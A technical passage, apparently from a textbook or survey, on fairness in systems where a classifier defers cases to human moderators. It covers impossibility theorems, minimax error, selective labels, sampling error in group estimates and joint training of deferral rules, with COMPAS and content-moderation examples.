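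The decisions for groups E and F satisfy equalised odds exactly, yet group E's error rate is almost twice group F's. Under equalised odds, the difference between two groups' error rates equals the difference between their base rates times the difference between the false negative and false positive rates. Here that is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The error rates are equal only if one of those differences is zero. Equalised odds also doesn't limit how high the error rates can be. Hardt and colleagues point out that a constant decision always satisfies it. Answering "negative" to every case would give both groups a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%, with overall error rates of 50% for group E and 10% for group F.

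### Why the definitions conflict with each other

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. Because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, a score that was equally reliable for both would almost inevitably have different error rates for each.

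The derivation takes three steps. In a group of n cases, the number of true positives is p × n × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of the positive decisions are right, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p) × n negative cases gives the false positive rate:

**FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)**

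If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives. With PPV and FNR equal, the false positive rate is proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica also found a lower false negative rate for black defendants, which widens the gap. On the moderation platform, with base rates of 10% and 25%, the false positive rate would be three times as high in group B.

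Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration in each group, and for two kinds of balance: the average score of truly positive cases must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of truly negative cases. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

**(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, and therefore x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)**

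With base rates of 10% and 25%, x would have to be one ninth of 1 − y and also one third of it. Both can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and there is no conflict. Even nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also covers human decisions and combined systems.

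Smola and Smola extend the conflict to every pair among demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. When base rates differ, a calibrated score has a different average in each group, so it can't have the same distribution in both, as demographic parity requires of scores. Under equalised odds, the groups' rates of positive decisions differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, so when base rates differ, both criteria hold only if TPR equals FPR, which means the decisions carry no information about the truth.

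Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Among the applicants, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of 2,000 young workers would repay on time. In both groups, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. This selection meets demographic parity and equalised odds, and the bank could have got the same result by drawing lots. It misjudges 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones.

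A designer can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the choice should depend on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. Group error is a reasonable measure when false positives and false negatives are about equally serious. Otherwise, a low group error can hide many mistakes of the more serious kind.

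Institutions can sometimes influence base rates, however. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who weigh the consequences when deciding whether to comply with a rule. The institution first equalises error rates by randomising some decisions, then adjusts penalties or rewards until both groups comply equally often. With equal base rates, equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together. But the same decision may then have different consequences in different groups. A platform might have to suspend members of one group for longer than members of the other after the same removal, which would be hard to defend. Penn and Patty compare such differences to fines that rise with income, but income is a much more acceptable reason for a heavier penalty than a protected attribute.

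### Why a minimax objective always has an answer

These conflicts cannot make a minimax objective impossible to pursue. Every available rule has a highest group error between 0% and 100%, so the designer can always reach the lowest such value or come as close to it as desired. The same is true of balanced error. However, there may be no rule that meets every equality constraint.

Charusaie and Samadi warn that even a single fairness constraint can be impossible to satisfy when a designer trains the classifier first and chooses the deferral rule afterwards. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of group A's violations and 60% of group B's, that moderators catch 85% and 75%, and that the platform can choose only what share of each group's posts to defer at random. The system's true positive rate is then between 85% and 90% in group A and between 60% and 75% in group B, so equality of opportunity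 is impossible. A designer who wanted the lowest possible worst-group false negative rate would defer all of group B's posts, which gives that group a rate of 25%. Training the classifier and the rule together makes the constraint satisfiable, because the system can at least fall back on making the same decision for every post.

This advantage is limited. A minimax method returns an answer even if the worst group's error is 40%, and a designer may assume that answer is acceptable. If no rule meets a constraint, the designer at least knows that the available systems fall short. The designer learns the same thing if an error bound γ is set too low for any rule to meet.

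### Where minimax and equality of opportunity meet

Minimax comes closest to equality of opportunity when the designer applies it to false negative rates instead of group errors. A positive decision for everybody trivially minimises that objective, so the designer needs another constraint or objective. For example, the designer can cap each group's false negative rate at γ and minimise overall error. All the groups' false negative rates then lie between 0 and γ, so their true positive rates can't differ by more than γ. A small γ therefore gives approximate equality of opportunity, although the cap doesn't require the groups' rates to be equal.

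Diana and colleagues applied the corresponding cap on false positives to the COMPAS data, because a false positive there can put someone in jail by mistake. When they minimised only overall error, the highest false positive rate of any group was about 37%. Overall error was 39% with a cap of 5% and 44% with a cap of zero, both measured on the training data.

The other restraint is scarcity. If a clinic has only 60 specialist appointments, it can't give one to everybody. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, measure a group's benefit by its true positives per member, meaning the share of the group that needs the resource and gets it. Max-min fairness makes the smallest group benefit as large as possible. They prove that this gives the same allocation as equality of opportunity with the most true positives, under these conditions:

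- the resource goes to a fixed share of people, less than half, and the designer uses all of it;
- more places for any group would always reach more people who need them, even at twice the capacity;
- the designer can adjust the allocation separately for each group;
- the groups have equal base rates.

Max-min fairness and equality of opportunity are equivalent when groups have equal base rates. If one group benefited more than the worst-off group, moving some places to the worst-off group would raise the minimum, so all groups benefit equally at the optimum. The benefit per member is the base rate times the true positive rate, so equal base rates then imply equal true positive rates. When base rates differ, equality of opportunity gives more to the group with the higher base rate than max-min fairness does. The two are also equivalent if the designer measures benefit per person in need,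 which amounts to applying the minimax criterion to false negative rates.

Despite the similar name, max-min fairness in this sense can require the opposite of minimax error. Suppose that a clinic has 60 appointments for two groups of 500 people, and that 50 people in each group need one. In the first group, the clinic's data identify 60 people, half of whom need an appointment. In the second, the data are useless, so only one appointment in ten goes to someone who needs it. Equality of opportunity gives 10 appointments to the first group and 50 to the second, so that 5 people in need get one in each group. The first group's error is 10%, but the second's is 18%, because 45 of its appointments go to people who don't need them. To minimise the worst group's error, the clinic would give all 60 appointments to the first group. Both groups' errors would then be 10%, but nobody in the second group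 would get an appointment.

Neither outcome is attractive, because the equal allocation reaches only 10 people in need, while giving everything to the first group reaches 30 but leaves the second with nothing. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a compromise that compares each group's true positives with the number it would have if it received every appointment. In this example, the compromise gives each group 30 appointments, which reach 15 people in need in the first group and 3 in the second. With two groups, it always reaches at least half as many people in need as the most efficient allocation.

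### Deferring cases to equalise the rest

Deferral can partly avoid the incompatibility theorems, which hold only when base rates differ. By choosing which cases to defer, a platform can equalize base rates among the cases it keeps. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues start from a score that is calibrated in each group. They defer cases at random, with a probability that depends on score and group, so that the kept cases have the same score distribution in both groups. Any rule that then decides the kept cases by score, ignoring group membership, has the same false positive rate, false negative rate, and positive and negative predictive values in both groups.

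Suppose that the platform's score takes only two values, 0.05 and 0.85. Group A has 7,500 posts with the low score and 500 with the high one, and group B has 1,500 and 500. The platform removes posts with the high score. If it defers 400 of group B's high-scoring posts, chosen at random, the kept posts match:

| | Group A | Group B, no deferral | Group B, kept posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
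| Base rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 47% | 15% | 47% |
| Removals that are right | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Posts left up that are harmless | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Matching the scores can require many deferrals. On the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues had to defer 60% of the African-American defendants, 67% of the white defendants, or 24.5% of both groups. They deferred mostly people with very high or very low scores, about whom the classifier was fairly confident, because the frequency of those scores differed most between the groups. Equalising only the reliability of the two decisions required fewer deferrals, 20% of African-American and 9% of white defendants, all from the uncertain middle of the scale.

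Deferring uncertain cases does little to balance predictions between groups unless the designer aims for it. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that letting models abstain when uncertain reduced their error but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) instead made demographic balance a constraint on the abstention rule, and found that a moderate amount of abstention avoided the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

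In both approaches, the guarantees don't cover the cases that the classifier defers. In the example, all 400 deferred posts come from group B, and 340 of them are violations. Even if the moderators judged every one correctly, the combined system would miss 47% of group A's violations and 15% of group B's. The base rates over all posts are 10% and 25%, so the theorems still apply to the final decisions. The combined system can also have unequal error rates across groups when the classifier and the moderators each have equal ones.

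The deferral can even harm the group it singles out. The classifier would have made 60 mistakes on those 400 posts by removing them all. If the moderators get 24% of them wrong, they make 96 mistakes, and group B's error rises from 7.5% to 9.3%, even though every rate is now equal across groups on the posts the classifier still decides. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the whole process might still count as fair if the second decision-maker never errs, but they expect a judge deciding on bail to be prone to errors and biases. Delay can also do harm. A deferred defendant may stay in jail until another hearing, and a delayed loan hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one.

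## Measuring each group's error

We have assumed so far that the platform knows every group's error, but in practice it must estimate these errors from a test set. For each test post, it needs the features that the classifier uses, the true label, the author's group and a moderator's decision. Any of these can be wrong or missing, often more so for one group than another. Even with perfect records, the estimates have sampling error, which is largest for the smallest groups.

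### Labels that are human judgements

Because the platform's reviewers supply the labels treated as true, a moderator's measured error is the rate at which the moderator disagrees with those reviewers. Suppose the moderators decide all 2,000 of group B's posts, and that they and the reviewers misread the same 100 harmless posts as violations. Those 100 mistakes are not counted, so group B's measured error is 5 percentage points too low. A classifier that read the posts correctly would have 100 extra errors counted against it, so the comparison would favour the moderators on the posts where they are biased.

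A label can also measure the wrong thing. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes an algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm ranked patients by health risk, using the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care, and gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Its aggregate performance figures did not reveal the problem.

Some datasets have no reference labels. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) trains on cases that have only noisy labels from several people. Such labels may be enough for training, but to measure error the platform needs at least a modest set of labels from people outside the moderation team, including some who read the dialect well.

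### Outcomes that only approval reveals

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied it as verification bias, where they know the disease status of only the patients whom doctors send for a definitive test.

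Measuring fairness only among approved people can be badly misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a fairness gap of zero among them does not imply a gap of zero overall. Equality of opportunity is the extreme case because every creditworthy person among the approved has, by definition, received a loan. The measured true positive rate is therefore 100% in each group, however many creditworthy applicants the lender rejected.

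The lender could use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the model's mistakes then enter the measurement. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε the amount by which the model overstates the repayment rate of those people. From the decomposition by Valdrighi and colleagues it follows that

**measured error = true error + r × ε**

If ε is 5 points in both groups but the lender rejects 30% of one group and 60% of the other, the measured errors are too high by 1.5 and 3 points. This creates a false gap of 1.5 points between the groups, even though the model is equally wrong about both. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore fill in the missing labels many times instead of once, which gives a range of plausible values for each performance measure.

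Another method gives more weight to the kinds of people whom the lender seldom approves. Suppose the lender tests a new model on past applicants, 500 with steady incomes and 500 with irregular ones. It approved 400 of those with steady incomes and 100 of those with irregular incomes, and the model is wrong about 20 approved people of each kind. The error among approved people is 40/500, or 8%. Dividing each count of mistakes by the approval rate for that kind of applicant gives 20/0.8 + 20/0.2 = 125 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, or 12.5%.

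Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine such weights with a model that predicts the loss on each case, and also adjust for differences between the old population and the one where the system will operate. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. They need four assumptions:

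- among people with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are like those without;
- the features predict outcomes equally well in the old and new populations, meaning that the same features imply the same chances;
- every kind of person had some chance of approval;
- the new population contains no kinds of people who were almost absent from the old one.

Nobody can test the first two assumptions from the data. The first is especially doubtful where human experts made the earlier decisions. If a loan officer rejected applicants because of something that came up in an interview, those applicants differ from approved ones with the same file. Human experts are worth consulting because they have this kind of unrecorded information, but it also makes their past decisions hard to learn from.

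A more cautious lender can report a range. Suppose it approved 600 of a group's 1,000 applicants and 60 of those defaulted. Its error is between 6%, if none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 46%, if all of them would have. That range is too wide to be much use, but *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows such ranges by setting explicit limits on how much rejected applicants may differ from approved ones. For example, if rejected applicants would default between two and five times as often as approved ones, the error is between 26% and 38%.

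Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what can be learned from the data about the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy when nothing is known about how the selection worked. Sometimes the data are enough to show that the current rule is inefficient. Liu and colleagues then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no further from demographic parity, whatever the missing outcomes are. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, and that figures based only on observed outcomes may misstate a system's accuracy.

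The moderation platform can measure error more easily than the lender because reviewers can still label a removed post. It should draw its test posts at random from the whole queue. Its logs would also give it selective labels, since nobody checks the classifier's decisions unless someone complains.

### What the moderators would have decided

The same logs contain moderators' decisions only for deferred posts. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) work out what can be learned from such data in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. If the platform can also run the classifier on the deferred posts, it can compare the classifier's errors with the moderators' directly. For group B's deferred posts, this would give the earlier figures of 200 errors for the classifier and 120 for the moderators. An outside auditor may not have the classifier's answers for those posts, and can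 then only compare posts just on either side of the deferral threshold. This comparison assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold, and its result holds only for borderline posts.

Neither comparison shows how often the moderators would err on the posts that the classifier keeps. The platform needs to know this before it changes the deferral rule, and it could find out by sending the moderators a random sample of those posts. If their true error rate on them is 16%, a sample of 200 would give an estimate accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

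Training is more demanding because learning to defer, in its standard form, requires every expert to decide every case in the training set, as *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) points out. Collecting real decisions, as Keswani and colleagues did from crowdworkers, costs money. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the cost by consulting at most one expert about each case, with little loss of accuracy. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) used as few as 20 examples per expert to predict when each of ten experts would be right, and filled in the other decisions. As the number of examples rose, systems trained on these filled-in decisions quickly approached the accuracy of systems trained on complete ones. But the experts were simulated and, unlike real moderators, each was always right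 about some categories of image and always wrong about the rest.

Filled-in decisions also can't be used to measure a moderator's error, because they are guesses about that error. Twenty real decisions are far too few. If a moderator's true error on group B's posts is 24%, an estimate from 20 posts could be off by 19 points.

### Missing and late group records

Many organisations do not know which group each person belongs to, or find out too late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 5.3 million US primary-care patients in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* Information on race arrived late for 73% of the patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half. An assessment of the first quarter of 2018, made as soon as the quarter ended, would have covered only 59% of the patients.

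The patients with late records were older and less healthy, so leaving them out distorted the results. Gosciak and colleagues measured how common certain conditions and tests were in each racial group, but late records can distort measurements of a classifier's error in each group in the same way. The early national figures were wrong by 2.15 percentage points on average, and more than 13% of the early figures for individual practices were wrong by over 10 points. In Arkansas, the early figures showed almost no difference in hypertension rates between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but fuller records for the same quarter later showed a gap of more than 5 points.

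One common remedy is to estimate each person's race from their name and address. In the same study, this made the estimated rates for individual groups more accurate on all six health measures, but significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups on only three. The study excluded the about 11% of patients who never had a usable record of race. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that estimated disparities can be far off when the average estimated probability of belonging to a group differs much from the group's true share, and offers bounds on the resulting bias.

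On the moderation platform, a dialect model might label 400 of group A's posts as group B's and 400 of group B's as group A's. If these mistakes are unrelated to how hard the posts are, the measured errors under P1 become 5.5% and 13% instead of 5% and 15%, which makes the gap a quarter smaller. If the dialect model mostly mislabels posts that moderators find easy, the measured gap could instead be too large.

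### How many cases an estimate needs

Now suppose that all the records are right. The platform draws 1,000 posts at random from its queue, of which 200 come from group B, and the system gets 24 of those wrong. The measured error is 12%. For a measured error e in a sample of n cases, the usual 95% interval, a range that includes the true error in about 95% of samples, is

**e ± 1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)**

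Group B's estimated error is 12%, plus or minus 4.5 points, so the true error could plausibly be anywhere from 7.5% to 16.5%. That range includes group B's errors under P1, P2 and P3, which were 15%, 11% and 10%. With the same number of labels, the platform could estimate group B's error more precisely by drawing 500 posts from each group. It could then weight the groups by their real sizes to calculate the overall error.

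Comparing policies takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between P2's 11% error and P3's 10%, with separate samples for the two policies, the platform needs roughly 14,700 of group B's posts per policy, but the queue contains only 2,000. P3 also raises group A's error from 7% to 9.5%, and detecting that increase takes only about 1,900 posts per policy. If the platform chose P3, it could therefore measure the harm to group A but not the benefit to group B.

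Testing both policies on the same posts requires far fewer posts, because only those that exactly one policy gets wrong affect the comparison. If P2 alone is wrong on 2% of posts and P3 alone on 1%, about 2,350 posts are enough. But the two policies defer different posts, so the platform needs a moderator's decision on every post that either policy would defer.

### The worst group in a sample

Minimax error is also hard to measure because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose five groups each have a true error of 10% and the platform tests 200 cases from each. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the highest of the five will average about 12.5% and the lowest about 7.5%. A report on this system would typically show a gap of about 5 points between groups with the same true error.

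Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common summaries of group differences all have this upward bias, including the gap between the best and worst groups. For the variance of the measured rates across groups, they give the exact relation:

**expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error**

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, adds more noise and requires a second correction. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it 99.7% of the time. Lum and colleagues then tested an income classifier on census data. The uncorrected figures showed clear differences in true positive rates by race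 and by age, but after the correction the data were compatible with no differences.

The simplest way to correct the estimate of the worst group's error is to pick the worst group on one sample and report its error on another. In the example with five identical groups, the second figure averages 10%, which is the true error. However, splitting 200 cases in half makes each estimate less precise, and the group that looks worst on the first sample may not be the worst. With 200 cases each, groups with true errors of 12% and 10% come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, so the platform should report every group's error on the second sample, with intervals.

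The same rule applies to choosing a policy. If the platform tests twenty policies and keeps the one with the lowest measured worst-group error, that policy has probably been lucky, and its error needs a fresh sample too. (Generalisation bounds, which limit how far the error on training data can stray from the error on new cases, deal with the same problem for trained systems.)

### Chance gaps in a parole experiment

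Sampling error can also make an intervention look successful. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were simulated and balanced across race, sex and whether the candidate had reoffended.

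For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates and took the absolute difference. The average difference fell sharply from one condition to the next, but the number of decisions each participant made also rose, from 8 in the first condition to 16 in the second and 32 in the third.

To see how much of this chance could explain, imagine a participant who has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy in all three conditions. With m decisions for each race, the average absolute gap is approximately

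**0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / m)**

| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured racial gap | Gap expected from chance alone | Measured sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 28 points | 24.5 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 20 points | 17.2 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points | 11.0 points |

An exact calculation shows that chance alone would produce gaps of 26.7, 19.2 and 13.7 points, which are as large as those in the study and fall just as steadily. The sex gaps fell as much as the racial ones, although the charts showed only racial bias and nobody told the participants that the AI might discriminate by sex. The number of decisions is therefore a more likely cause of the improvement than the charts.

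Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation with synthetic data and found the variability from the unequal numbers of questions to be "non-significant", though they give no figures. This finding is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They used absolute gaps so that one participant's bias against Black candidates would not cancel another's bias against white candidates. But absolute gaps are never negative, so chance differences don't cancel either. They conclude that the explanations led to significantly fairer decisions than unexplained recommendations or people working alone. The statistical test does show that the average gaps differed between conditions (p = 0.0002 for race), but they would be expected to differ even if nobody's bias had changed.

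A better design would use the same number of decisions in every condition, preferably 32, because chance contributes less to the gap when there are more decisions. The existing data could also be reanalyzed by repeatedly drawing 8 decisions per person from the longer conditions, four for each race, and recalculating the gaps. If the gaps rise to about 27 points, the number of decisions explains the result. If they stay well below 27 points in the condition with charts, the explanations probably had an effect.

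### Intersecting groups

Error is hardest to measure for narrow groups, such as the regional dialect within group A, which has 400 posts and a 30% error rate. A random test set of 1,000 posts from the queue would contain about 40 in that dialect, so the estimated error rate could be off by 14 percentage points either way.

Combining attributes quickly increases the amount of data needed. Three attributes with four values each produce 64 groups, and 200 cases from each would make 12,800. A random sample must be much larger because the groups are unequal in size. To include 200 cases from a group that makes up 1% of the population, it needs 20,000 cases. Roy and colleagues point out that true positive rates depend only on positive cases. If a tenth of that group's cases are positive, the sample needs 200,000 cases to include 200 positive ones. With more groups, the highest measured error also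 tends to overstate the worst group's true error by more. With 64 groups of 200 cases and a true error of 10% in each, the highest measured error averages about 15%.

Real datasets can contain few people from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a dataset of 20,413 patients, only 508 of whom are Asian. The dataset also has more patients of unknown ethnicity than Black patients. A random sample of 511, the minimum size for building the model under a standard formula, would contain about 13 Asian patients.

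A group can be so small that no result would be conclusive. If an organisation refuses half of all applicants, four refusals out of four in one group would happen by chance 6% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for each group size. Tests in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs with 5 cases in the subgroup and about 95% with 120. Standard formulas are also unreliable for small groups. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), their actual error rates were close to the nominal ones only with about 200 cases or more.

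Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, fit one regression model to all the subgroups together instead of counting errors separately in each. An estimate for older women who write in a dialect can then draw on data about other older people, other women and other writers of the dialect. Their estimates were considerably more accurate than separate counts, especially for small subgroups. However, the model can miss a problem specific to one combination of traits. Tests of how well the model fits can reveal this, but they have little power when the subgroup is tiny.

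*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a subgroup without a significant gap as unresolved rather than fair, and then collecting more data, merging groups or examining how the decision procedure works. For the regional dialect, the platform could ask reviewers to label all 400 posts in the queue, which would reduce the uncertainty from 14 points to about 4.5.

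## Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

Once a platform can measure each group's error, it can train the system to reduce that error. Charusaie and Samadi use an example of four cases to show that the simplest plan, connecting a fair classifier to fair moderators with a deferral rule, can still produce an unfair system.

### Two fair parts, one unfair system

Suppose that the queue contains four kinds of post, all equally common and all violations.

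| Kind of post | Classifier | Moderator | Best available result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (group A) | right | wrong | right, if the classifier keeps it |
| 2 (group A) | wrong | right | right, if the moderator gets it |
| 3 (group B) | right | right | right either way |
| 4 (group B) | wrong | wrong | wrong either way |

The classifier and the moderator each catch half of each group's violations when working alone, so each satisfies equality of opportunity exactly. The most accurate deferral rule leaves kind 1 with the classifier and sends kind 2 to the moderator. The system then catches all of group A's violations but only half of group B's. No deferral rule can change group B's result, because the classifier and the moderator make the same mistakes on group B. Any rule with an overall accuracy above 50% therefore treats the groups unequally. A platform that tested the classifier and the moderator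 separately would miss this disparity, because all four error rates would be identical.

The combined system is no worse for either group than the classifier alone. It lowers balanced error from 50% to 25% and leaves group B's error at 50%. With these two parts, the platform could make the groups' error rates equal again only by raising group A's.

Retraining the classifier is a better solution. Suppose it learned to catch kind 4 instead of kind 3. On its own it would still catch only half of group B's violations, but the moderator could handle kind 3, and the system would make no mistakes. How much a classifier helps group B depends on which mistakes the moderators make, which is the main reason to train the classifier and the deferral rule together.

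### When joint training pays

Keswani and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 artificial points in three clusters of about equal size. In one cluster, a straight line separates the positive cases from the negative ones. In the other two, no classifier can predict the labels better than chance, but one expert is always right about the second cluster and another is always right about the third. A linear classifier trained alone is fitted to all three clusters and reaches 67% accuracy. A method from crowdsourcing research, which treats the finished classifier as one more worker and models each worker's errors, reaches 83%. Joint training reaches 100%, because the classifier needs to fit only the first cluster and the experts handle the other two.

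Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, compared joint training with a simple two-step method. The two-step method trains the classifier first, then trains a second model to predict when the human will be wrong, and defers when the classifier is more likely to err than the human. On photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed the rest, their joint method was right 79.5% of the time and the two-step method 62.1%. Real experts' strengths are rarely divided so neatly, and with human annotators the difference almost vanished. The joint method scored 92.4% on hate speech against 92.1% for the two-step method, and on COMPAS the two-step method was slightly ahead, at 67.7% against 67.0%. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the two-step method first. These figures are for overall accuracy, and the four-post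 example shows that a system can do well on that measure while all of the improvement goes to one group.

### Madras and colleagues' penalty for unequal error rates

Madras and colleagues were the first to include fairness in the training of a deferral system. For each case, their model produces a prediction and a probability of deferral, π. The training loss for the case is then

**(1 − π) × classifier's loss + π × human's loss**

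Suppose the classifier's loss on a post is 0.5, the moderator's is 0.2, and π, the probability of deferring to the moderator, is 0.6. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and training can reduce it by raising π. The factor 1 − π also gives less weight to the classifier's mistakes on posts that the system will probably defer, so training improves the classifier mainly on the others. After training, the system defers whenever π exceeds one half.

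They add a penalty to this loss for violating equalised odds. The penalty is the average of two gaps between the groups, one in false positive rates and one in false negative rates, multiplied by a constant that the designer chooses. Under P1, the platform's current policy, the false positive rates are 3% and 16% and the false negative rates are 23% and 12%, so the gaps are 13 and 11 points and their average is 12 points, or 0.12. The penalty applies to the final decisions, so training can reduce it by changing the classifier's predictions or by changing who decides. Unlike balanced or minimax error, the penalty depends only on the gaps, so making the better-off group worse off reduces it just as well as helping the other group.

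Madras and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and on a set of health insurance records, where the task was to predict whether patients had other serious conditions and the groups were people over and under 70. Their stand-in for the human, a second classifier with extra information, came in three versions:

- an accurate one that ignored fairness, with an error of 24% on COMPAS against 29% for an ordinary classifier;
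- a highly biased one, which they trained with a negative penalty so that it was rewarded for unequal error rates;
- the inconsistent one already described, with randomly flipped answers for younger defendants or, in the health data, for male patients.

With the accurate and the biased stand-ins, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and equalised odds than learning to reject with the same penalty. When the stand-in was biased, the system deferred at different rates for the two groups and adjusted how much it deferred overall. When the stand-in was inconsistent, the system deferred less in the subgroup where the stand-in's answers were unreliable and more in the other.

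They also split the people into four subgroups, by race and age on COMPAS and by age and sex in the health data, and recorded the lowest accuracy of any subgroup. This lowest accuracy was highest in the most accurate deferral systems. That is close to a minimax result, although the training did not aim for one. The evidence is fairly weak, because the plots show only the best of many runs on the test data. The extra information was also unrealistic. On COMPAS it was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no judge could know in advance.

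In the later comparison by Mozannar and colleagues, the loss did best on one artificial dataset, with 99.2%, but reached only 55.0% on the photographs, well below the two-step method. They attribute such failures to the loss being hard to minimise in practice.

### A separate loss for each group

The committee that Keswani and colleagues designed removes a post if the weighted sum of the votes, s, exceeds one half. For training, they turn the sum into a probability,

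**p = eˢ / (eˢ + e¹⁻ˢ)**

which exceeds one half exactly when s does. The committee's log-loss is −log p if the post is a violation and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. For a sum of 0.62, p is 0.56, and the log-loss is 0.58 on a violation and 0.82 on a harmless post. The full training loss is

**joint loss = α₁ × classifier's loss + α₂ × committee's log-loss**

The classifier votes in the committee, so it would learn something even if α₁ were zero. But an untrained classifier votes almost at random, so the deferral system would soon give it a low weight, and the classifier would then learn very slowly. To prevent this, Keswani and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and let α₂ grow from 0 at the first training step to 0.5 at the fourth and 0.9 at the hundredth. If α₂ grew too slowly, the classifier would be trained to fit the whole queue, which would undo the benefit of joint training.

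Fairness enters through the way they average this loss. Let L_g be the joint loss averaged over group g's cases only. The three versions of the system then minimise:

- plain: the sum of the L_g, each multiplied by the group's share of the cases;
- balanced: the simple sum of the L_g;
- minimax: the largest L_g.

If group A's loss is 0.3 and group B's is 0.6, the plain objective is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, the balanced objective is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the minimax objective is the larger loss, 0.6. The minimax objective needs a special algorithm, but ordinary gradient descent can minimise the other two. The platform must know each author's group during training, but not when it decides new posts.

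Three additions make the method more practical. A penalty for each expert, proportional to the expert's weight, reduces unnecessary consultation. During training, the system randomly ignores each expert's vote some of the time (a technique called dropout) so that it does not rely entirely on the best expert. The variant that consults only a few experts draws them at random, with each expert's chance of selection proportional to their weight.

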